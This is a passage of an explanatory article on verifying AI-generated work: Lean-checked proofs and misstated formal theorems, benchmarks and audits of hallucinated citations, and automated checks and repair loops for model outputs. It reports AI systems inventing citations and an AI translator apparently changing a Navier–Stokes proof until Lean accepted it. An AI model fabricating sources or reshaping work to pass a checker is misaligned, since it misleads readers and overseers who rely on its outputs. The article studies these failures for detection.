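On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

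None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had formalised the argument as written, so the case fits the view that formal checking catches such errors. The evidence is weak, though, because all three withdrawals stem from one error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a better than even chance of being in one without Lean code anyway. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Retraction Watch lists proof repairs and corrected statements among the changes.

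Lean code in the same folder as a paper does not necessarily prove the paper's main result. A Xena Project post counts about 38 of 290 main theorems (13%) that the code does not even state. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result, but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the post suggests that some formalisations were unfinished when released.

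### When the formal statement is wrong

Even a complete proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. The Xena Project gives this attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no valid proof can exist, so anyone who tries to prove it should discover the mistake.

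A mistake that makes the theorem easier is much more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version, using the fact that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. A simple statement with the same flaw would be:

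```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 6 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

For *n* = 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement because 6 − 20 counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted Karazoupis's proof, since the statement is true. But 3 + 3 equalled the target for only one of 999,998 even numbers. More kernels would not have found the discrepancy, but a program that tried a few examples with ordinary arithmetic found it at 20.

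An expert can spot these errors in a short statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that determine what this theorem means take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena Project post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

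According to the same post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. A working proof is weaker evidence against a mistake like the one in the Goldbach example, which makes the theorem true for a trivial reason.

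People can also misdescribe a formal result after the proof is finished. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the web pages were stronger than what the files proved.

A correct formal theorem does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and that the Lean version does not match the written one. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this result doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

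If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is true even if the proof Lean checked differs from the written one. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps, because Lean may not have checked those steps.

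## Checking citations against bibliographic databases

Citations are easier to check than proofs, because the checker only has to confirm that a publication with the given title, authors, venue and year exists. Public databases can confirm this for most citations. Crossref, the main registry of identifiers for scholarly works, alone covers more than 140 million works. But a citation can be right in some fields and wrong in others, whereas a package name is either in the package registry or not.

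### The forms of false citations

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) sorts false citations into 14 types. The table shows the main ones. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work. Anyone who enters the code at doi.org is redirected to the work's page.

| Type | Example | Lookup that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead identifier | The DOI 10.9999/nips2024.1847 | Enter the DOI at doi.org, which has no such code |
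| Real identifier, other details | A working DOI beside an invented title and authors | Fetch the DOI's record and compare the fields |
| Real authors, invented title | Real researchers credited with "A Novel Approach" | Search several databases for the title |
| Title one word off | "Attention Is All You Want" (the real paper has "Need") | Find the closest title and compare it word by word |
| Real title, wrong authors | A real paper with another paper's author list | Find the title and compare the authors |
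| Real paper, wrong venue | A paper from the NeurIPS conference cited as ICML | Find the title and compare the venue |
| Entirely invented | Plausible authors, title and venue, none of which belong together | Search several databases and find nothing |

A program that only tests whether the DOI works can settle the case in the first row. It accepts the citations in the other rows if their DOI works or if they have no DOI.

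Kim and colleagues also classified 72 false citations found in real papers. Forty were entirely invented, 10 had a dead identifier, 8 gave real authors an invented title, and 5 had a title that was nearly right. The only evidence that an entirely invented citation is false is that no database has a matching record, and this evidence is weak because databases also miss some genuine papers.

### Comparing a citation with a record

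Authors and databases write the same title in slightly different ways, so most checkers measure similarity instead of requiring an exact match. The free tool that Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes removes capital letters and punctuation and then computes

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where lev(*a*, *b*) is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. Without spaces, "Attention Is All You Want" and the real title both have 21 characters and differ in four, so their similarity is 1 − 4/21, or 81%. In a title of 80 characters, the same four changes would leave a similarity of 95%. A program that accepts anything above 85% would catch the first error and miss the second. With a much stricter threshold, it would start rejecting genuine citations that omit a subtitle.

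Comparing the authors helps, but the result depends on how a program weighs them. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker that scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines the scores:

$$S = 0.60\,s_{\text{title}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{authors}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{journal}}$$

The tool labels a citation "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores from 60 up to 80, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60. A citation with a real title, entirely wrong authors and the wrong journal scores 60, so the tool never labels it "likely hallucinated". If the tool fails to extract the authors, it uses the title's score in place of the authors' score, which raises the same citation to 85 and makes it "verified".

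The researchers gave the tool 100 false citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The partial group averaged 93.6 for title and 8.1 for author, so mainly the author names revealed that these citations were false. But because the test included no genuine citations, a program that flagged every citation would have scored 100 out of 100.

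### Detection and false alarms in HALLMARK

HALLMARK measures both kinds of error. It has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 false. Nearly all the genuine ones are papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the false ones are real entries with one or more fields changed, and the rest come from language models, from the researchers themselves or from published papers. These results are for a public subset of 513 genuine and 606 false entries. The models answered from memory unless the table mentions a search:

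| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 with search | 99.0% | 3.7% |

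DeepSeek-V3.2 detects about as many false citations as the Claude models, but mostly because it flags nearly everything. The models' figures are also less stable than they appear in the table. Four months earlier, with the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.7 had a detection rate of 75.2% and a false-positive rate of 7.2%. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%.

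The last two rows involve the researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, which searches several databases, picks the closest record and compares it field by field. Kim and colleagues warn that they developed the program alongside the benchmark, whose categories partly mirror the program's own checks, so they treat its results as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. The program performs worse outside machine learning. On biomedical papers with clean records, its false-positive rate was 11.2%, and it returned no verdict on 71% of the genuine ones.

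The cascade passes a citation to a language model only if bibtex-updater can't reach a verdict. In this test bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. The model classified 151 of those as false and 2 as genuine, and left 84 undecided, which the scoring in the table counts as flags. If the researchers had flagged all 237 without using a model, only two verdicts would have been different. The impressive result therefore comes almost entirely from the first stage, which had already confirmed nearly all the genuine papers. Confirming genuine papers is probably much easier for well-known conferences than for the literature as a whole.

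False citations may also be getting harder to detect. On a separate set of ChatGPT-written citations, Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false ones from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer papers and more often got the details of real ones wrong.

### Why database access raised false alarms

In HALLMARK, letting a model look papers up made it wrongly flag more valid citations. Giving Sonnet 4.6 access to bibtex-updater raised its detection rate from 78.1% to 99.0% in runs from the same month, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 12.7% to 43.1%. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found nothing, although no database is complete. Crossref, for instance, may lack preprints (papers that authors post before publication), regional journals and older works.

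To isolate the effect, the researchers searched three databases for every entry's title and applied three different rules to the same search results, without any model:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule removes most false alarms, but it misses every citation that gives a real title with the wrong authors or venue, because the search finds the title. Bibtex-updater therefore also flags citations that contradict the record it finds, which raises it to 82.0% at about the same false-positive rate.

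A program that treats failed requests as missing papers can overcount false citations. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), a study of five models' answers about orthodontics, counting citations whose lookup had failed as nonexistent raised the measured rate of false citations from 74.2% to 89.8%. As with package names, the remedy is to add a third verdict, "unknown", for failed lookups.

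A model can also disregard correct results from a database lookup. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater first and put its findings in GPT-5.1's prompt, the model's false-positive rate fell to 14.4%. But the model flagged only 47.8% of the citations with swapped authors, while bibtex-updater alone caught 98.5%. GPT-5.1 apparently treated many of the correct findings as database errors.

### Papers newer than the training data

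A model without a search tool can only compare a citation with what it remembers. It has no memory of a paper published after its training data ends, so the paper looks just like an invented one. HALLMARK includes 300 genuine conference papers from 2024 and 2025 to test this:

| Model | False-positive rate, 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
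| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 99.3% of the genuine papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends in August 2025, flagged 56.8% of them. The two Claude models performed well on these papers, either because they judge unfamiliar papers more carefully or because they had seen these ones in training. The researchers' follow-up tests did not establish which explanation is correct.

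Each of the eleven models tested, including both Claude models, wrongly flagged about 95% or more of the genuine biomedical papers from 2026. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as its reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. Ordinary code can compare a year with today's date, so there is little reason to leave that check to a model.

Reminding a model that its knowledge has a cutoff helps less than it seems to. With such a reminder, GPT-5.1 flagged none of the genuine recent papers it judged, but it gave no verdict on 94.4% of all the recent citations and 52.7% of the older ones. Checking databases only partly solves the problem, because some take weeks or months to add new papers.

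### Results on real reference lists

Benchmark entries are tidier than the references in actual manuscripts. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested checkers on both. Their generated set has 3,586 genuine citations and 2,500 deliberately altered ones, and their real-world set has 2,889 correct citations and 467 false ones from actual papers:

| Checker | Generated: detection | Generated: false positives | Real-world: detection | Real-world: false positives |
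|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| The researchers' own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is realistic because GPTZero detected 72.4% of the false citations in both that set and the set from real papers. But GPTZero's false-positive rate was nearly three times as high on the real papers, and GPT-5.2, which flagged no correct citations in the generated set, flagged almost half of them in the real papers. The generated set may imitate false citations well, but it doesn't reliably show how a checker treats genuine ones. The researchers' own system, which searches the web and then scholarly databases, performed much more consistently across the two sets, though here too the developers of the best tool built the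 benchmark.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five research tools on 104 references from three documents; 33 of the references were faulty. RefChecker flagged 32 of the faulty references but also 36 of the 71 correct ones. CheckIfExist, Abbonato's tool, flagged 31 faulty references and 34 correct ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest correct references, 20, but caught only 18 of the faulty ones. Some errors occurred because the tools misread references in PDF files before looking them up. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but all five had false-positive rates far above bibtex-updater's 5.1% on HALLMARK.

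### Precision when few citations are false

Even a false-positive rate of 5% is a serious problem when nearly all citations are genuine. Let π be the share of citations that are false, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. A checker correctly flags a share *d*π of all citations and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − π). By Bayes' rule, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

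Suppose 2% of citations are false, the rate Kim and colleagues assume for a conference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives

$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.02}{0.476 \times 0.02 + 0.050 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0095 + 0.0490} \approx 0.16$$

About one flag in six is right. The table applies the same calculation to other checkers from HALLMARK, for 10,000 citations of which 200 are false:

| Checker | False citations caught | Genuine citations flagged | Precision |
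|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |
| Cascade | 198 | 363 | 35% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches nearly twice as many false citations as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but someone has to check twelve times as many flags. The ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate, *d*/*f*, matters more than detection alone, because a tool that doubles both rates gains no precision. Detection still counts for more when a missed fabrication would do serious harm, or when an author is checking a single reference list and has time to look up every flag.

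The 2% is a rough guess, and the true rate is probably lower in most fields. Badalova and Mayr summarise a study by Zhao and colleagues, which estimated that in 2025 0.39% of references were hallucinated on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site used mainly by social scientists. If the rate were 0.39%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would fall to about 4%.

### Screening by conferences

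The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR (2026) explains that a program extracted the references from each paper and looked for them in several databases and on the web. The program had a "significant false positive rate", partly because some authors had translated non-English titles into English, which no exact search would find. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviews, checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without further review, but allowed appeals.

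That much human checking was necessary. If a program wrongly flags 5% of genuine references, independently of each other, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of at least one flag. A conference that rejected papers based on flags alone would wrongly reject nearly all such papers.

However, human reviewers don't reliably catch false references unaided. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports that GPTZero scanned 300 of the submissions and found more than 50 hallucinations, each of which three to five reviewers had missed. The company offers a citation checker, so it has an interest in the result.

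ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent literature during its final checks on accepted papers. According to ACL, reviewers had already spotted many nonexistent references during peer review, and those submissions had been excluded. An automated system flagged the further papers, and senior organisers confirmed that the references did not exist. ACL rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans. ACL later added that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

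### The audit of biomedical papers

The largest audit so far covers about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

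The researchers checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. A false-positive rate of 5% would have produced nearly 4.9 million false alarms. To avoid this, according to Badalova and Mayr, they counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. They also used an AI model to filter out mismatches caused only by formatting, and checked samples by hand.

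Such a strict test must miss some fabrications. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and its validation estimated precision but not recall, so the true number is probably higher. Zhao and colleagues counted how many more titles went unmatched than before language models became common, and estimated the rate for the same archive at 0.27% of references in 2025. That is far above one in 24,000, though their method could also count real works that no database lists.

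Neither study shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible explanations. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain uncorrected.

### Invented court cases

Courts have the same problem. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the volume and page number of a different, real case, just as an invented reference can have the working DOI of another paper. A program can catch this by looking up the number and comparing the names. Giving a model access to a database does not by itself prevent such errors. Neralla and colleagues cite research in which commercial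 legal tools still produced invented cases, even though the tools search for sources and their makers advertised them as free of hallucinations.

### Real works with wrong details

Researchers and conferences disagree about whether citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as a hallucination. Under the instructions for ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, a reference counts as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a remotely similar title. The instructions explicitly exclude wrong venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". CiteAudit is stricter still and labels a citation fake if any important field doesn't match the record, with some allowance for name formats and preprints.

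A good argument for the narrow definition is that people have always made such mistakes. Abbonato cites older studies in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. By contrast, *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that people rarely invent whole citations, and that doing so could count as misconduct in papers that use citations as data. The argument for the wide definition is that a wrong detail can indicate that a model wrote the reference and nobody checked it.

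The choice affects which checker looks best. Kim and colleagues identified four of their types as real works with wrong details: a wrong venue, a preprint presented as a published paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. On a second HALLMARK subset, these make up 139 of the 519 false entries. The researchers scored the checkers in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones:

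| Treatment of the four types | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging them is correct | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Flagging them is a false accusation | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The cascade leads in the first two rows, but under the third treatment bibtex-updater has the highest score of all 20 configurations tested. The cascade flags 99.3% of these citations and bibtex-updater flags 59.7%, so counting such flags as mistakes lowers the cascade's score more.

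Even this comparison doesn't fully follow ICML's rule. HALLMARK treats the other ten types as works that don't exist, but some of them also start from a real paper. One type keeps the title and replaces the author list, which ICML would not call a hallucination. Another changes a single word of the title. Moving those types as well could change the ranking again.

A checker can avoid much of the dispute by reporting "no such work found" separately from "work found, but the venue differs". A conference looking for fabrication could then act only on the first result, while an author correcting a reference list would want both.

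None of these checks shows whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose an article says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial that found no effect. The DOI works and the title, authors, venue and year all match, so every tool described here would accept the citation. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that such unsupported citations can distort clinical recommendations just as invented ones can. To find them, a checker has to read the cited paper and understand both its result and the claim.

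## Turning observed errors into checks and retries

The checks described so far use shared references, such as a package registry or a bibliographic database. Most tasks also have their own requirements. For example, a film service may want its model-written recommendation notes to be under 100 words and not to mention the user's ethnicity, and no public database lists these requirements. Developers usually discover such requirements by reading bad outputs. They can then write code that catches the error next time, ask the model to correct it, or change the prompt.

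### From prompt revisions to checks

Developers who see a bad output often add a sentence to the prompt. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li et al., 2024) treats these additions as a record of known errors, and its program compares each version of a prompt with the one before. In the paper's film example, the third version adds a request for a concise note, the fourth a limit of 100 words, and the seventh a ban on mentioning race or other sensitive attributes. SPADE gives each change to GPT-4, which first describes what to check and then writes Python functions to check it. A function can check a word limit by counting, and a vaguer requirement such as conciseness by asking a language model a yes-or-no question.

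SPADE reads every version because developers often delete instructions to save money but still expect the same behaviour.

Many of the generated checks are bad. For an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the response for words like "unrelated". Other functions crashed, or required a phrase that no real output contained. The nine prompts in the main test also produced between 15 and 106 candidate checks each, and applying all the candidates for a prompt would have rejected every output.

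### Selecting a small set

An output passes only if it passes every selected check, so an extra check can catch more errors but can also add false alarms. To choose between checks, SPADE needs some outputs that a person has labelled good or bad. It then looks for the smallest set of checks *F*′ that meets two conditions:

$$\text{minimise } |F'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{detection rate}(F') \geq \alpha, \quad \text{false-positive rate}(F') \leq \tau$$

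The developer chooses α and τ. Suppose a developer has labelled ten film notes, of which notes 1 to 4 are bad and notes 5 to 10 are good, and has three candidate checks:

| Check | Bad notes caught | Good notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: at most 100 words | 1, 2 | None |
| B: a model judges the note concise | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| C: no word from a list of sensitive terms | 3, 4 | 6 (about a film with a car race) |

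The developer wants to catch all four bad notes and flag no more than 25% of the good ones. Each check on its own stays within the 25%, but none catches all the bad notes. The combinations give:

| Set | Bad notes caught | Good notes flagged | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 (17%) | No |
| A and C | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 (17%) | Yes |
| B and C | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 (33%) | No |
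| A, B and C | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 (33%) | No |

Only A and C will do, although B catches more bad notes than either of them.

With three checks, a program can try every combination, but 50 checks have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Even if no check raises a false alarm, finding the fewest checks that together catch every bad output is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. All known methods that solve every such problem can take impractically long as the number of checks rises. The real cases were small enough that a standard solver took at most 1.2 seconds.

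The bigger difficulty is the shortage of labelled outputs. The test prompts had about 75 examples each, of which about 34 were bad. If none of the bad outputs were too long, SPADE would drop a useful length check because that check caught nothing. A second version of SPADE therefore also penalises leaving out a check unless a selected check makes it redundant. For example, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two entries makes a separate check for a JSON list unnecessary. SPADE uses GPT-4 to identify these redundancies, and about 82% of those it identified were real.

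The researchers compared this version with a simpler method that keeps every check whose own false-positive rate is at most 25%. They report 14% fewer checks and 21% fewer false failures, meaning good outputs that the checks reject. Their results, averaged over the nine prompts, show that these are differences in percentage points. The simpler method kept 56% of candidate checks, and this version kept 42%. The false-positive rate fell from 32% to 10%, and the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 93%.

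Part of this improvement was guaranteed because SPADE applies the 25% limit to the whole set of checks, while the simpler method applies it only to each check separately. For outfit suggestions, the simpler method kept 67 checks that each met the limit but together rejected 88% of the good outputs. The researchers also measured both rates on the examples SPADE used to select the checks, so the rates on new outputs are probably worse.

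### Criteria for new prompts

A new prompt has no earlier versions to learn from. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with a collection of 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and 12,623 criteria for judging the outputs. One prompt asks for no more than five highlights from a financial table. A good criterion is that the response has at most five, which is easy to measure. The researchers consider "specific and not overly broad" a bad criterion because it is vague, and correct spelling a bad one because it applies to any task.

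They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to suggest criteria for a prompt. Both scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the reference criteria, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o, and were more than twice as fast. But GPT-4o had also written the reference criteria, in three steps with spot checks by people, and the small models had trained on criteria from the same process. The scores therefore show that the small models imitate this process well. The study did not test whether their criteria lead to checks that catch more errors.

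### Criteria change as people read outputs

People change their minds about what a good output is, whereas SPADE assumes that the labels are fixed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine professional developers using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that best match those marks. The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs.

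We can't tell how common criteria drift is from nine people working on one supplied task, but it can leave automatic selection relying on outdated labels. If a developer marks a 120-word film note as good on Monday and sets a 100-word limit on Tuesday, Monday's label counts against a correct length check. The developer then has to regrade the old examples and select the checks again.

Developers can also test a check by giving it outputs they know to be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with 500 faulty tool calls. A strict validator accepted none of them, but one that looked mainly for the required keys accepted 87%, including calls with the wrong tool name or wrong values.

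### What a retry can fix

When a check rejects an output, a program can simply run the prompt again. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are chance events. Suppose a share *s* of prompts always fails, and each attempt at any other prompt fails with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts. The share of prompts that still have no acceptable output after *k* attempts is

$$s + (1 - s)\,p^k$$

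The table uses *s* = 5% and *p* = 20%, which gives a failure rate of 24% on the first attempt. The last column shows what would happen if every prompt had the same 24% chance of failure each time:

| Attempts | 5% of prompts always fail | All prompts alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.08% |

The first retry appears to work in both columns. After three attempts, though, 5 of the remaining 5.8 points come from prompts that fail every time, so further retries cost money with little benefit. Models often repeat the same invented package name in every run, so *s* is well above zero for some kinds of error.

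*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts produce at least one right answer for 61% of the problems. If all the problems were equally hard, this would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰ = 96%, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

### What the error message adds

A repair loop changes the prompt before each retry. The program returns the rejected output to the model with the error message, asks for a correction, and stops after a set number of attempts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out that at temperature zero a model gives the same reply to the same input, so the prompt has to change. With a good error message, the model can also correct errors that would otherwise recur on every attempt, which in effect lowers *s*.

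*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) shows both the strength and the limits of checks and retries. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models had to follow a schema that appeared only in the prompt. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated each output, and a model whose output failed got up to three retries. All 475 first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because the model wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. After one error message, 240 of them passed, and 451 passed within three retries.

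The other 24 all ended with a field that was too long. It had been too long since the first attempt, but the parser stopped at the fence and reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received an error about length only once before its retries ran out. Verma therefore suggests removing the fence first, validating what is inside, and returning the resulting error. This seems sensible, though Verma has not tested whether it would have fixed the 24.

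Sometimes it is better to change the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters when the limit was 250. When Verma raised this limit and two similar ones and checked the same outputs again, all 18 length errors disappeared. Many limits are just guesses that a developer can raise, but this isn't possible when a database column requires the shorter limit.

Repairs are becoming less necessary on simple schemas. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), GPT-5.6 needed none, and GLM-5.2 needed 7 in 250 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 needed one, but two of its responses remained invalid after repair.

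An error message helps more if it includes valid alternatives. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a Qwen model playing text adventure games won 14 of 50 with ordinary error messages and 36 of 50 when the messages also listed the permitted values. A Llama model's wins rose from 8 to 29. On a subset of 15 games, raising the number of calls from four to eight with the ordinary messages won no additional games. A validator for the stationery records could return an error stating that HP-240 does not exist and listing the real codes, though the model might then pick the wrong one.

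Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured how quickly the gains run out. They ran several programming tools for up to ten repairs with three inexpensive models. The table shows the average increase in completed tasks over the previous step:

| Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, with a basic prompt | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
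| Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Writing code, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Writing code, tests only in the feedback | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the gain comes in the first three or four repairs. The last two rows describe nearly the same tool, but the 871.4% in the last row is inflated because the model did not see the tests until its first attempt had failed. The first repair therefore mostly supplied information that the prompt could have included from the start.

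### Repair with JSON and TOON

First attempts and final results can give quite different pictures of a format, as Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, found with 21 models. Token-Oriented Object Notation, or TOON, is a compact alternative to JSON that names the fields of a table only once:

```
items[2]{product,quantity}:
  HP-204,12
  HP-310,5
```

Each model wrote four kinds of record ten times at temperature zero, with up to three repairs. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt and after repair:

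| Record | JSON | JSON with constrained decoding | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of users | 94.8% → 94.8% | 92.9% → 100% | 90.5% → 90.5% |
| Order | 81.9% → 81.9% | 78.6% → 83.3% | 74.3% → 78.6% |
| Invoice | 90.0% → 90.0% | 87.6% → 95.2% | 0% → 52.4% |
| Company with departments | 18.6% → 43.8% | 21.9% → 48.1% | 0% → 48.6% |

With plain JSON, repair made no difference to three of the four records. At least six models scored exactly 75% before and after repair, presumably because they always got three records right and the fourth wrong. TOON gained the most on the two records where every first attempt had failed. Models have seen little or no TOON in training, so the error messages may have supplied rules whose JSON equivalents the models had already learned.

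Developers should look at accuracy both before and after repair. With constrained decoding, Hermes 4 405B got 35% right at first and 100% after repair, while with plain JSON it stayed at 92.5%. Constrained decoding is better if only the final answer matters, but it used about 46% more tokens.

These results are better than an ordinary repair loop could achieve, because Matveev's program compared each output with the correct record and requested a repair if they differed. It therefore caught wrong values as well as broken formats. An ordinary loop has no correct record to compare against, since a developer who already had one would not need the model.

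### Revising the prompt

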